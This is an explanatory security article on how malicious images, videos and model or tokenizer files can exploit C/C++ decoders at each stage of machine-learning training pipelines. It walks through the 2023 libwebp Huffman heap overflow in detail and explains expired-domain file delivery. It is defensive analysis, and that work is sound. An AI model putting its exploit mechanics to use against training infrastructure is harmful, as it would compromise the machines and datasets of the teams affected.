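# Media decoders and tokenizer file parsers as attack surface in training data pipelines

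## Why decoding a file can let its author run code

Machine-learning models train on arrays of numbers. The photographs, recordings, videos and saved models collected for training are files in dozens of formats, which software must first convert into numbers. A parser reads a file's structure: its header, the counts and lengths in it, and the offsets where its parts begin. A decoder turns a compressed image, sound or video into raw pixels or samples. Opening a video usually takes both, since a parser must read the container (the MP4 or MKV wrapper around the streams) before a decoder for the right codec (the compression method, such as H.264) can produce frames.

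Many of these files come from strangers. Whoever made a file chose every byte in it, including the numbers the parser and decoder rely on, and in some programs a wrong number is enough to let that person run code on the machine that opens the file. This happens mostly in code written in memory-unsafe languages, usually C or C++, which do not stop a program from reading or writing outside the memory it set aside.

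Most machine-learning programs are written in Python, which checks that an index is within bounds. Requesting the ninth item of an eight-item list only raises an error. But Python is slow at repeating a small operation over millions of pixels, and good C libraries for the common formats already existed before today's machine-learning frameworks. Python packages therefore call those libraries through a foreign function interface, which lets code in one language call functions in another. The programmer sees only the line of Python that opens an image, not the C code it runs.

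*A Comprehensive Study of Native Code Bugs in Python Applications* (Yang and Cai, 2026) reports that native code makes up 38% of the numerical library NumPy, 42% of PyTorch and 57% of TensorFlow. The study also examined 216 bugs in the C parts of Python projects. The most common symptom, in about a third of cases, was a crash or an unexpected exit, and roughly three quarters of those came from memory-safety errors. The sample covers all kinds of Python projects, and its memory errors were mostly mistakes in counting references to objects or uses of a null pointer, so the study is better evidence of how much C code Python libraries rely on than of how often decoders fail.

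Some of that C code ships inside Python packages. *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) found that 1,878 of the 100,000 most popular packages (about 2%) contain a bundled library, a copy of a native library that operating system updates do not change. Through dependencies, those packages affect 28% of the Python package index.

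### An overflow in numbers

In a hypothetical image format, each pixel takes one byte. A file's header gives a width of 100 and a height of 80, so the decoder multiplies the two and allocates a buffer of 8,000 bytes on the heap, the memory that a program reserves while it runs. It then unpacks the compressed data and writes pixels into the buffer until the data run out. An ordinary file with this header unpacks to 8,000 pixels, but an attacker can make one that unpacks to 9,000. If the decoder doesn't check whether it has reached the end of the buffer, it writes the last 1,000 bytes past the end and overwrites whatever the program keeps there.

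This is a heap overflow. *CWE-122*, an entry in the catalogue of software weaknesses maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, defines it as a write past the end of a buffer on the heap. The broader term, out-of-bounds write, covers any write past the end or before the start of a buffer, and an out-of-bounds read is the same mistake made while reading. The decoder in the example could not have caught the problem by comparing the file's length with 8,000, because the length of compressed data does not show how many pixels it will produce. The decoder has to check inside the loop that writes the pixels, which is also the loop that programmers most want to keep fast.

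A file can cause the same damage even when its header and data agree. Suppose the decoder stores its products as 32-bit integers, whose largest value is 4,294,967,295, and the header gives a width and a height of 65,537. The true product, 4,295,098,369, does not fit, so the result wraps round to 131,073, and the decoder reserves 131,073 bytes for an image of more than four billion pixels. It then writes past the end of the buffer, starting at the last pixel of the second row. Programmers call the faulty multiplication an integer overflow. In *Characterizing and Understanding Software Security Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning Libraries*, Shiri Harzevili, Shin and colleagues (2022) gathered 596 security flaws from the source histories of five libraries. Integer overflow was the most common type, with 135 cases, though much of the arithmetic in those libraries has nothing to do with reading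 files.

Real decoders have failed in this way. *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes a flaw in how OpenCV, a widely used computer-vision library, read BMP images. The code kept the colour table in a fixed-size buffer and took the number of colours from the file, with no upper limit. The fix for another BMP flaw on the paper's list rejects any width or height that is not positive or exceeds a maximum, and multiplies the two in 64 bits so that the product cannot wrap around.

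### From a crash to code execution

The effect of an overflow depends on what lies beside the buffer and how freely the attacker can choose the extra bytes. Usually the program crashes, as MITRE notes of buffer overflows generally. The write corrupts something the program soon needs, or it touches memory the process does not own and the operating system stops the process. A crash on a training cluster wastes time, and it may happen again each time the job restarts and reads the same file.

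Silent corruption is worse because nobody notices it. The extra bytes overwrite data the program goes on using, perhaps a label or another image in the same batch, and the job finishes with wrong values.

An out-of-bounds read leaks memory when the decoder copies bytes from beyond a buffer into its output. Those bytes may include a password, an access key or the addresses of the program's code. The attacker still has to see the output, which is easy on a website that sends back a thumbnail of each upload but harder with a training job that returns nothing to the person who supplied the file.

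Code execution is the worst outcome. Programs store function pointers, the addresses of code they will call later, in memory. C++ objects usually rely on them, and MITRE notes that even a C program normally has a table of them that its runtime uses. If an overflow replaces one of these addresses with one the attacker chose, the next call that uses it jumps there and runs the attacker's instructions as part of the process.

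A crash alone does not show how far up this scale a flaw can go. *Beyond Source* (2026), a study of security risks in Python bytecode, sorts its crashes by symptom into 748 groups that show only a loss of availability and 261 that show signs of possible memory corruption. It warns that even those signs do not prove that anyone could exploit the crashes.

Address space layout randomization (ASLR) makes a heap overflow harder to exploit. It places code and data at unpredictable addresses each time a program starts, so an attacker who can overwrite a function pointer does not know which address to write, and a wrong guess normally crashes the program. MITRE treats ASLR as an extra layer of defence and not as a complete solution, because exploits frequently pair the overflow with a second bug that discloses addresses. An out-of-bounds read that looks harmless in a bug report may disclose the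 addresses an exploit needs.

Privilege also limits what injected code can do, because the code gets the rights of the process it has entered. If a decoder runs under its own account, with no network access and one readable directory, an intruder can do little without exploiting a further flaw to escape the process. If it runs inside a training worker that holds cloud credentials and can write to the dataset, the intruder can use those credentials and change the data.

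### What a severity score measures

Publicly reported flaws usually receive a number in CVE, the public list of known software vulnerabilities, and a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, where 9.0 or more is critical. Public databases typically publish only the base score. The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023), from FIRST, the non-profit that owns the system, says this score measures severity and should not be used alone to assess risk.

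The guide uses an image-conversion library as its example. The analyst cannot know which programs will use the library, so must assume a reasonable worst case, in which a program accepts images over a network, passes them to the library unchecked and runs with high privileges. Each particular program then needs its own score. If it opens only local files, the attack vector changes from "network" to "local", and if it never calls the faulty function, its score is 0.

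"Local" is misleading here, because FIRST also applies it when one system receives a malicious file over the network and passes it to a separate program that contains the flaw. By that rule, a flaw in a job that decodes images a crawler saved earlier is local, even though the person who made the malicious image may be far away.

A package can depend on a vulnerable library without being able to reach the faulty code. Alexopoulos and colleagues traced a set of known flaws in native libraries through the Python packages that depend on them. They found 3,831 packages that pin a vulnerable version, but only 312 contain code that can reach the faulty function. The proportion varies widely by function. For a flaw in the font library inside the image package Pillow, it was 104 of 3,424 packages. For one in FFmpeg, the video library inside the package PyAV, it was 57 of 107, probably because the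 flaw is reached through the function that delivers decoded frames, which is what people install PyAV for. These counts are upper estimates of how many packages an attacker could exploit, since a package may reach the function without letting an attacker control its input.

The absence of a CVE number is also weak evidence that code is safe. Shiri Harzevili and colleagues found no CVE entries for NumPy in September 2021, but counted 150 security flaws in its source history. They missed at least one CVE entry, from 2017, which Xiao and colleagues list.

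### Poisoning and pickle

Data poisoning also uses malicious images or texts, but the files are valid and decoders handle them correctly. A model trained on them learns something harmful, such as a wrong label for a certain face, so the harm appears only in the trained model. An overflow takes effect during decoding, before the model has learned anything. Discarding the image afterwards for low quality does not help, because the decoder has already run.

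Data poisoning and attacks on software can still overlap. Xiao and colleagues note that poisoning needs no software flaw, but they also observed that machine-learning frameworks and ordinary image viewers sometimes read the same file differently. A person checking a dataset by eye could therefore approve a picture that the model never receives. An attacker with code running on a training machine can also change the data or the weights directly.

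An attack through pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, doesn't need a memory error either. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and the loader follows them, including any calls to Python functions. Whoever wrote the file can therefore run code while every component works as designed, and ASLR doesn't prevent this. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) lists memory errors separately from unsafe loading of serialized objects, the class that includes pickle. It ranks out-of-bounds writes 5th, out-of-bounds reads 8th, unsafe loading of serialized objects 15th and heap overflows 16th.

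Pickle has so far been the more common route in software for large language models. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*, classified 529 flaws and attributed 28 to unsafe deserialization during model loading and 6 to memory corruption in the parsing of model files. (They list HDF5 among the pickle-based formats, but it is a binary format for arrays, which a C library parses.) Moving to a format that holds only data removes the code execution that pickle allows by design, but a parser still has to read the file, and Wang and colleagues found memory corruption in formats that people adopt because they seem safe.

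### The 2017 experiments

Academic work on such flaws in machine-learning software goes back at least to 2017, when Stevens, Hong and colleagues published *Summoning Demons*. They looked for bugs in OpenCV and in Malheur, a program that sorts reports on malicious software into families. They used fuzzing, running a program on huge numbers of automatically altered inputs and recording which ones make it fail. Because a fuzzer notices only crashes, they suppressed the crashes from file parsing and made OpenCV crash whenever it reported finding no face. After 10.1 million variations on a portrait, the fuzzer produced a JPEG that Google Photos displayed properly but OpenCV rendered so badly that it missed the face.

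They found seven bugs, including one in the library scikit-learn and one in libarchive, which Malheur uses to unpack archives. Three received CVE numbers. The attack on Malheur is the closest to an attack on a training pipeline, because Malheur takes in a batch of files from many sources. A single crafted archive could overwrite the table of features in memory, including the entries for other people's files. The researchers ran that attack with ASLR switched off, and say a real attacker would need a second bug to bypass ASLR. The bugs that only skewed results got no CVE numbers, and maintainers marked many of them as not to be fixed.

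As a defence, Stevens and colleagues suggested first opening each image with Python's imaging library and discarding those that fail to load. Of 3,197 images that crashed OpenCV, 7 passed this filter, or 0.22% (the paper misprints the figure as 0.0022%). The filter keeps nearly all of these images from reaching OpenCV, but it is itself a decoder with its own C code, and it now processes the attacker's bytes first.

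Later that year Xiao and colleagues examined the frameworks Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch and the packages they depend on, 137 of them for Caffe alone. They obtained 15 CVE numbers, 11 of them for OpenCV, and describe the likely effect of 12 as a crash or another denial of service. They exploited the colour-table flaw with a crafted BMP image that made a sample image classifier included with Caffe open a remote shell, which lets an attacker type commands on the machine. They do not report whether ASLR was on. They also claim that OpenCV's developers never confirmed the earlier group's bugs, but that group writes that the maintainers had acknowledged three.

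Larger surveys followed, including *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which covers 3,049 vulnerabilities. The 2017 evidence from Xiao and colleagues is indirect for training pipelines. They name malformed training data and malformed models as routes of attack, but they took over a trained classifier reading one image.

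## Where training pipelines open untrusted files

A training pipeline can handle files in six stages, though real pipelines skip some and merge others. During collection, a program fetches files from the web or copies them from someone else's dataset. During intake and preview, a service checks the files a person uploads and may show a thumbnail. During filtering and labelling, other models score or caption the material, and the team discards what scores badly. Training-time loading turns the remaining files into arrays while the model learns. Model and tokenizer loading reads the base model and its tokenizer, which splits text into numbered pieces. Export converts the finished model into a format that others can run.

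The first decode is when a decoder or parser first processes the attacker's original bytes. Every later stage, including the training machines, also receives those bytes unless the pipeline replaces the file with a newly encoded copy at that point.

### A scraped image

Many public image datasets contain only web addresses and captions, because their makers lack the storage or the legal right to distribute the images. Anyone who wants the images has to download them, often with img2dataset, an open-source Python tool by Romain Beaumont. According to PyPI's *img2dataset* page, the tool starts several processes, each with many download threads that only fetch bytes. The parent thread of each process then opens the images one at a time, resizes them and writes them to disk.

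OpenCV, a C++ library, opens the image files and passes JPEG, PNG and WebP data to C libraries. Its Python package includes its own copies of those libraries, among them libwebp. OpenCV identifies a format by the first bytes of the data and ignores the file name, so a file called `photo.jpg` can reach the WebP decoder.

The decoder therefore runs in a process that needs network access to download pictures, permission to write the dataset and, if the dataset goes to cloud storage, the storage keys. The process also runs for a long time. A shard, the tool's unit of work, holds 10,000 pictures by default, so code injected by one picture could tamper with thousands of others from unrelated sites.

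By default, the tool resizes each picture to fit within 256 by 256 pixels, adds a white border and saves the result as a new JPEG. It first decodes the picture during collection, and later stages open the file that OpenCV wrote. People mostly resize pictures to save space. Beaumont estimates that a machine fetching 1,350 pictures a second has to write up to 130 megabytes a second if it keeps the originals, and up to 30 if it resizes them.

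Teams that need full resolution may keep the original files. With resizing off and `skip_reencode` on, OpenCV decodes each JPEG once, but the original bytes go to disk. `disable_all_reencoding` stores every file without checking that it is an image, so the first decode happens in whatever program opens the archive next. The risk is easier to overlook when a team resizes only pictures above a certain size and also skips needless re-encoding. Small JPEGs are then stored unchanged, and an attacker can keep a picture small enough to qualify.

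The tool can also reject pictures that are too small, too large or too elongated. These filters don't protect the decoder, because the tool decodes each picture to get its dimensions.

The pipeline then filters and labels its pictures, and may drop most of them. DataComp-1B keeps 1.4 billion of the 12.8 billion image-text pairs in CommonPool. LAION-Aesthetic keeps 120 million of the more than five billion in LAION-5B, using scores for beauty, watermarks and unsafe content. The scoring program has to decode the rejected pictures too, typically with Pillow on a machine with graphics cards.

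img2dataset can pack training images into tar archives for WebDataset, a Python library that reads them sequentially. WebDataset unpacks the archives in Python and can pass each image to Pillow, which uses C code to decode common formats. OpenCLIP, an open-source program for training image-text models, loads its data this way and skips any image that raises a Python exception. This handles ordinary broken files, but an out-of-bounds write raises no exception, so skipping doesn't protect against it.

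PyTorch normally runs this loading in worker processes beside the training process, under the same user account and usually with the same credentials.

Other loaders use different libraries in a similar role. torchvision, PyTorch's companion package for images, opens files through Pillow or through its own C++ functions, which call C libraries for JPEG, PNG and WebP. NVIDIA's DALI moves part of the decoding to the GPU, but C++ code on the CPU still reads the headers. All of this work runs inside the training process.

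FFCV, a loader built for speed, converts the dataset before training. In its source code, the function that writes a JPEG compresses an array of pixels with OpenCV, so the native decoder that runs during training opens JPEGs the team made itself. An attacker's file gets no further than the conversion program, which is the first to decode it unless another program opened it earlier.

### What re-encoding does not remove

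Re-encoding an image discards the original file's structure. The decoder reduces the file to an array of pixels, and the encoder writes those pixels to a new file with its own headers, lengths and compressed data, so malformed fields don't carry over to the copy. This protects machines later in the pipeline but not the one doing the re-encoding, because its decoder has already processed the malformed fields.

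The pixels survive except for what resizing and compression lose, so a poisoned image may well stay poisoned. If an out-of-bounds read copied some of the process's memory into the image, that memory may also survive as a patch of noise in a dataset that the team might later publish.

Text from the original file also survives. By default, img2dataset extracts an image's EXIF data, the metadata a camera writes into the file, and saves it with the picture and caption. The EXIF parser is written in Python, so an overflow there is unlikely, but later programs still receive untrusted strings. If the team has turned off resizing, the new file also keeps the dimensions the attacker chose, and an enormous image can exhaust a training worker's memory even if it is correctly encoded.

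### Expired domains

An attacker could put a picture on a website and hope that a crawler finds it. With a published dataset, the attacker can know which addresses will be requested, because the list is public and fixed, but the files at those addresses can change. When a domain's registration lapses, anyone can buy the domain and serve new files in place of the old pictures.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that, at July 2023 prices, someone could control at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images, by buying expired domains for $60 a year. Expired domains hosted 0.71% of that dataset and 6.48% of PubFig, a 2010 collection of celebrity faces, though not all of those domains were for sale.

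Newer datasets still contain expired domains, though fewer. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release in August 2022, expired domains available for under $1,000 already hosted 0.1% of its images. Carlini and colleagues later added three datasets from 2023 to their table, which had 0.09% to 0.24% of their data on expired domains. OffSecML's *Practical Poisoning of Web Scale Training Datasets*, a wiki page on the same attack, repeated the search in October 2023 and concluded that control was still "within the grasp of many".

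An attacker who buys an expired domain can only poison downloads made after the purchase, so the researchers measured how often people still download the datasets. They bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets, answered every request with "not found" and logged it. They counted a visitor as a downloader only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's addresses under their control, including at least one on each of the six domains. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. About 77% of all requests carried the user-agent string that img2dataset sends, so most probably came from a program that would have passed the reply to OpenCV.

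The largest datasets had fewer complete downloads because people mostly download subsets of them. For example, LAION-Aesthetics consists almost entirely of pictures from LAION-2B-en, so someone who buys a domain listed in the larger dataset may also reach people who download the smaller one.

Carlini and colleagues studied poisoning, which requires an attacker to control some fraction of the data. An attack on a decoder needs only one file, and one cheap domain might be enough to deliver it, but the attacker also needs a flaw in the victim's installed version of OpenCV or Pillow and usually some way around ASLR. Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could deliver files to real dataset downloaders. They did not test whether a delivered file could take over the downloading machine, so that remains an inference.

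The researchers found no evidence that anyone had used this route. In the dataset CC-3M, one domain fitted the pattern, but its new owner was only serving advertisements. For LAION-400M, they no longer had the original files, so they compared what the pictures show, using numerical summaries from the image model CLIP. A malicious file that still displays the original picture would pass this test, so the test provides only weak evidence about attacks on decoders.

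"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" proposes storing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file's exact bytes, in the dataset's index. Checking a hash requires no decoder, so a downloader can discard a substituted file before any decoder opens it. Six of the datasets the paper examined adopted such checks after the researchers contacted their maintainers. img2dataset also supports them, but users have to turn them on.

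Checking pictures against an exact hash can reject harmless files. By April 2022, five months after the release used for comparison, 175 million of LAION-400M's 408 million pictures had changed by the researchers' measure, mostly, it seems, for innocent reasons. An exact hash would reject all of those, along with pictures that a website had only recompressed. It also would not protect against a file that was malicious when the dataset's maker first indexed it, since the hash would match.

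### A video clip

Re-encoding video takes far more compute than re-encoding images, so pipelines have more reason to keep the original streams. Collection tools such as video2dataset, a counterpart of img2dataset, rely on FFmpeg, a C library that reads almost every container and codec. FFmpeg can cut a clip from a longer video by copying the compressed stream into a new container. This parses the attacker's container but doesn't decode the frames, so they reach the next stage still compressed and unchanged.

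YouTube re-encodes uploaded videos, so an attacker there does not choose the compressed bytes that a downloader receives. A clip from a private website or a dataset hub, however, can arrive exactly as its author made it.

Suppose someone shares the clip through Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Its servers have to open files uploaded by outside users to produce the dataset previews on its website. The company's first decode of the clip can therefore happen during preview generation, long before anyone trains on the data.

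A team that downloads the dataset will often read it with Hugging Face's Python library, Datasets. The library leaves each file compressed and runs the decoder when a program accesses the example. Hugging Face's *Load video data* guide describes two steps for video. Reading the video column creates a decoder object from TorchCodec, PyTorch's package for video and audio, and reads only the metadata. The object then decodes frames when the program requests them.

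The first step is probing, which means opening a media file to find out its format, streams and length. The container doesn't always record these, so FFmpeg sometimes has to decode a few frames to determine them. A job that only drops clips longer than a minute can therefore run the same decoder as a job that trains on every frame.

The order of indexing can affect how many files a program opens. `dataset[0]["video"]` opens the first clip, but `dataset["video"][0]` can create decoder objects for the entire dataset. Hugging Face warns against the second form for speed reasons. It can also expose the program to every file when it needs only one.

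People also decode in parallel to save time. Hugging Face's example for streamed datasets uses up to 32 threads and can run 20 times faster. Threads share one process's memory, so an overflow caused by one clip could damage others being decoded at the same time.

Audio works the same way now that Hugging Face has moved audio decoding to FFmpeg. According to its *Load audio data* guide, the library uses TorchCodec to decode and resample each recording when a program accesses it.

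Setting `decode=False` on the column turns off automatic decoding. The program then receives a path or the raw bytes, which it can copy, count or hash without running a media decoder. For streamed datasets, the equivalent is `dataset.decode(False)`. Postponing the decoding doesn't make the file any safer, but it lets a team choose where to decode it, for example in a separate process without network access or credentials.

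Filtering on stored metadata also reduces the number of files a machine opens. The table format Lance stores the original video bytes beside columns such as the caption and an aesthetic score, so a program can select rows by score and fetch only those videos. But an earlier program had to decode the videos to compute the scores, and the videos that pass the filter are still the original files.

### A fine-tuning upload

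A hosted fine-tuning service trains a copy of an existing model on examples that a customer supplies, so the provider's decoders process bytes that the customer chose. Providers publish format and size limits but generally don't name their decoders, so an outsider has to infer from those rules where the provider first decodes a file.

OpenAI's rules point to intake. OpenAI's *Vision fine-tuning* guide says that the company scans images before training and excludes those that contain people, faces, children or CAPTCHAs. A scan for faces needs pixels, so something must decode each image first. (The service is closing. OpenAI shut out organisations new to fine-tuning in May 2026 and will accept no new self-serve jobs from January 6, 2027.)

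Google Cloud's video tuning service appears to open videos at least twice. According to the *Video tuning* guide, the service drops any example whose video is too long and stops the job before training if that removes more than 10% of the dataset. It can only do this by probing the files first. If an example uses only part of a video, the service decodes that segment during tuning.

Together AI's *Vision fine-tuning* guide covers open-weight models such as Qwen and Gemma. Together AI rejects a file at upload if it contains an image with one side more than 200 times as long as the other, so a parser reads at least the image headers at that point.

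How files arrive affects who controls them. Together AI accepts only images embedded in the training file, which fixes the bytes at upload. Amazon Web Services (AWS) requires customers to keep their media in the same storage bucket as the dataset, according to AWS's *Preparing data for SFT on Amazon Nova 2*. OpenAI and Google Cloud also accept public web addresses, in which case the bytes are controlled by whoever runs the website when the service fetches the file, who may not be the customer. A customer who builds a training file from old links could unknowingly pass on an image from an expired domain.

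In a training recipe from Fireworks AI, the customer's machine, rather than the provider's, downloads linked images and decodes embedded ones. A malicious image from the web therefore reaches the customer before it reaches the provider.

The formats these services accept vary a good deal. Google Cloud's *Image tuning* guide and its audio counterpart refer to the general lists of formats Gemini models accept, in *Image understanding* and *Audio understanding (speech only)*. The video formats below come from the equivalent list for prompts, in *Video understanding*, and tuning may accept fewer.

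| Service | Images | Video and audio | How files arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | JPEG, PNG, WebP; 10 MB each | None in the vision guide | Embedded, or from a web address |
| AWS (Nova 2) | PNG, JPEG, GIF, WebP; 10 MB each | MOV, MKV, MP4, WebM; 50 MB and 15 minutes | The customer's storage bucket |
| Google Cloud (Gemini) | PNG, JPEG, WebP, HEIC, HEIF; 20 MB each | Video: FLV, QuickTime, MPEG, MP4, WebM, WMV, 3GPP; 100 MB. Audio: AAC, FLAC, MP3, M4A, OGG, PCM, WAV, WebM; 100 MB | Storage bucket, or a web address |
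| Together AI | PNG, JPEG, WebP; 10 MB each | None in the vision guide | Embedded only |

All four accept WebP. AWS also takes PDF documents, a format that can contain images in several compression methods of its own.

The video entries are mostly containers, and a container's name reveals little about which decoder will process the file. An MKV file can hold video in almost any codec, including some that hardly anyone uses. A service may restrict codecs after reading the container, but if it checks only that the file is an MKV, a customer can choose any decoder in the installed copy of FFmpeg. File-size limits don't help much either, because they cap only the compressed size.

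### Models, tokenizers and exports

The untrusted files in model loading come from whoever published the base model and include no media. A team that fine-tunes an open model downloads its weights and tokenizer, often onto the machines that will train it. Customers of a hosted service mostly choose from the provider's own list of models, so this stage usually doesn't open files they supply.

The parser's programming language depends on the file format. Safetensors, a common format for weights, has a parser written in Rust, which normally prevents out-of-bounds access. Hugging Face's tokenizer library is also written in Rust. SentencePiece, which many language models use as their tokenizer, is a C++ library that reads a binary model file. llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, uses C and C++ code to read GGUF files. Older Keras models may use HDF5, which has a C parser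 and was also involved in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face.

A team writes its own files during export, but some of their contents come from outside. Converting a model to GGUF can mean opening the original SentencePiece file again, and the converted file includes the publisher's vocabulary and settings. The machine that does the conversion may also hold the credential for publishing under the team's name. A malformed tokenizer file could reach this machine even if it never processes training images.

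The table lists the main libraries at each stage. For Python packages, the language column gives the language of the code that does the decoding or parsing.

| Stage | Input | Library | Language | Who controls the bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Scraped image | OpenCV, through img2dataset | C++ and C | Whoever runs the website at the time of download |
| Collection | Scraped video | FFmpeg, through video2dataset | C | The video's author, or the platform if it re-encodes uploads |
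| Intake and preview | Fine-tuning upload | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | The customer, or the owner of a linked website |
| Filtering and labelling | Stored image | Pillow | Mostly C | The pipeline's own encoder if it re-encoded the image; otherwise the website |
| Filtering and labelling | Stored video | FFmpeg | C | The video's author, unless someone re-encoded it |
| Training-time loading | Image | Pillow (through WebDataset or Hugging Face Datasets), torchvision, DALI, FFCV | C and C++ | As in filtering; with FFCV, the team's own encoder |
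| Training-time loading | Video or audio | TorchCodec with FFmpeg | C++ and C | The file's author, unless someone re-encoded it |
| Model and tokenizer loading | Safetensors weights | safetensors | Rust | The model's publisher |
| Model and tokenizer loading | GGUF or HDF5 weights | llama.cpp; the HDF5 library | C++ and C; C | The model's publisher |
| Model and tokenizer loading | Tokenizer file | SentencePiece | C++ | The model's publisher |
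| Export | Trained weights with the original tokenizer | SentencePiece, through llama.cpp's Python converter | C++ | The training team for the weights, the base model's publisher for the tokenizer |

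## The 2023 WebP overflow and the copies of libwebp in Python packages

Most programs that open WebP images use the same C library, libwebp. In September 2023 Apple and Google fixed a heap overflow in the library's decoder that attackers had already used against an iPhone. The fix reached phones and browsers within days. Python users got it later because Pillow and OpenCV, which open images at several stages of a training pipeline, included their own copies of libwebp.

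### The attack on an iPhone

Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found the attack while checking the phone of an employee of a civil society organisation based in Washington, DC. According to Citizen Lab's *BLASTPASS* (2023), the attackers were using it to install NSO Group's Pegasus spyware. It was a zero-click attack, meaning that the phone decoded a malicious image in an iMessage attachment without the owner doing anything. Image crawlers also decode images that nobody has chosen to open.

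Apple reported the flaw to the WebP project on September 6 and released an update for its phones the next day. That same day, libwebp's developers put a proposed fix in their public code repository. Google released a fixed version of Chrome on September 12. At first, outsiders could only guess from these dates that Apple and Google had fixed the same flaw. *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* (Beer, 2025), from Google's Project Zero team, confirmed this using captured copies of the malicious files.

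The malicious WebP file had a name ending in `.png`, but Apple's software, like OpenCV, chose a decoder from the file's contents and so decoded it as WebP. The file was 5.5 megabytes, but the compressed picture took up only about a kilobyte. Nearly all the rest was metadata that arranged the phone's memory so that the overflow would overwrite something useful to the attacker. Beer found that this arrangement seemed to work on only a small range of iOS versions, and his own early attempts on test phones produced only crashes.

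### Code lengths and lookup tables

WebP has a lossy and a lossless format, and the flaw was in the lossless decoder. Lossless WebP uses Huffman coding, which represents common values with shorter sequences of bits than rare ones. No sequence is the beginning of another, so the decoder can always detect where one ends.

The file stores only the length of each sequence. The decoder reconstructs the sequences by sorting the values by length and assigning them sequences in counting order. If four values A, B, C and D have lengths 1, 2, 3 and 3, they get 0, 10, 110 and 111. This saves space, but it also lets whoever makes the file choose lengths that no encoder would produce.

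A decoder can read a Huffman code faster by looking up several bits at once than by following it one bit at a time. libwebp allows codes of up to 15 bits, and a single table covering every 15-bit pattern would need 32,768 entries, so libwebp uses a first-level table with 256 entries, one for each eight-bit pattern. If the code is eight bits or shorter, the entry gives the value directly. If it is longer, the entry points to a small second-level table, where the decoder looks up the remaining bits. Common values have short codes, so most lookups finish at the first level.

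A smaller example of the same method uses a first-level table that covers two bits and a maximum code length of four. If the values A, B, C and D have code lengths 1, 2, 3 and 3, the first level needs four entries and the second level needs two, for C and D. No valid code for four values needs more than six entries, so a programmer could reserve exactly six.

If a file instead gives the lengths 1, 4, 4 and 4, the rule produces the codes 0, 1000, 1001 and 1010. The last three begin with 10, so they share a second-level table, but that table must now cover two more bits, so it needs four entries.

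| Entry | Lengths 1, 2, 3, 3 | Lengths 1, 4, 4, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (bits 00) | A | A |
| 2 (bits 01) | A | A |
| 3 (bits 10) | B | Pointer to second level |
| 4 (bits 11) | Pointer to second level | Unused |
| 5 | C | B |
| 6 | D | C |
| 7 (outside the buffer) | | D |
| 8 (outside the buffer) | | Unused |

The decoder writes D past the end of the buffer. The lengths 1, 4, 4 and 4 don't form a valid code, because some bit patterns, such as 1111, lead to no value. A decoder can check for this by adding up the fraction of all possible patterns that each codeword uses, which is 1/2ⁿ for a codeword of length *n*. In a complete code the fractions add up to 1, as they do for lengths 1, 2, 3 and 3 (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8), but for 1, 4, 4 and 4 they add up to only 11/16.

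### The precomputed buffer

A lossless WebP image needs at least one set of five Huffman codes: one each for red, blue and transparency, one for green combined with the lengths of repeated stretches, and one for the distance back to the pixels being repeated. libwebp stored the tables for these five codes one after another in a single heap buffer and set the buffer's size from a list of precomputed values. The code change that introduced these tables, *Speed up Huffman decoding for lossless*, gives the worst-case table sizes.

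| Huffman code | Number of values | Entries reserved |
|---|---|---|
| Green and repeat lengths | 280 to 2,328 | 654 to 2,704 |
| Red | 256 | 630 |
| Blue | 256 | 630 |
| Transparency | 256 | 630 |
| Distance | 40 | 410 |
| Whole set | | 2,954 to 5,004 |

Green has a range because an optional cache of recently used colours can add as many as 2,048 values. Each entry takes four bytes, so the smallest buffer was 11,816 bytes.

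The change made decoding 5.8% faster on average over 1,000 images, with gains from about 1.6% for photographs to 10% for graphics. The older code built a tree and checked whether it was full before adding nodes. The new code dropped this safeguard and wrote table entries without checking its position against the end of the buffer, because the developers had calculated that the buffer would always be large enough.

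The sizes were correct for valid codes. The security researcher Ben Hawkes worked out the cause of the overflow with a collaborator known as mistymntncop and published it in Isosceles' *The WebP 0day*. Hawkes reproduced the sizes with the same calculation tool. He also checked every valid code for the 40 distance values and found none that needed more than 410 entries.

The overflow happened because libwebp built the table before checking whether the code was complete. It rejected codes with too many short lengths while building the table, but it detected gaps only at the end. A code with gaps could need more than 410 entries, just as the miniature code needed more than six, and libwebp wrote the extra entries before rejecting the image. The calling program could therefore receive an ordinary "invalid image" error after its memory had already changed.

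The fix, *Fix OOB write in BuildHuffmanTable* (Rabaud, 2023), makes libwebp check a Huffman code before writing its table. libwebp first runs the table-building function without writing anything. If the code is invalid, this trial run fails and the decoder stops. If the code is valid but needs more room, libwebp allocates more memory. Hawkes, who said the patch seems to work "almost by accident", searched for a valid code that would need the extra memory and found none, so in practice the trial run alone prevents the overflow.

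### Why fuzzing missed it

Google's OSS-Fuzz project had been fuzzing libwebp for years, and its coverage reports showed that the fuzzers exercised the lossless decoder extensively. But coverage records only which lines ran, not which values they handled, and the line that caused the overflow runs whenever libwebp opens an ordinary lossless image.

To reach the end of the buffer, a file has to fill the first four tables to their maximum size with valid codes, then supply an invalid code of a particular shape for the last. If one bit is wrong, the decoder reports an error and the buffer doesn't overflow. A typical fuzzer keeps an altered file when it makes the program run new code. A file with three full tables runs much the same code as one with none, so the fuzzer is unlikely to keep it and build on it.

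After the fix, Google released a new fuzzer for libwebp's Huffman routines. Hawkes ran it briefly on the old code, and it didn't find the flaw. Isosceles contrasts this with an earlier overflow in the font library FreeType, also discovered through attacks, which fuzzing would have caught if anyone had set up the fuzzers to call the library correctly. Hawkes suspects that whoever found the WebP flaw found it by reading the code. A long fuzzing record is good evidence that a decoder has no simple mistakes, but fuzzing missed this flaw from version 0.5.0 of libwebp to version 1.3.1.

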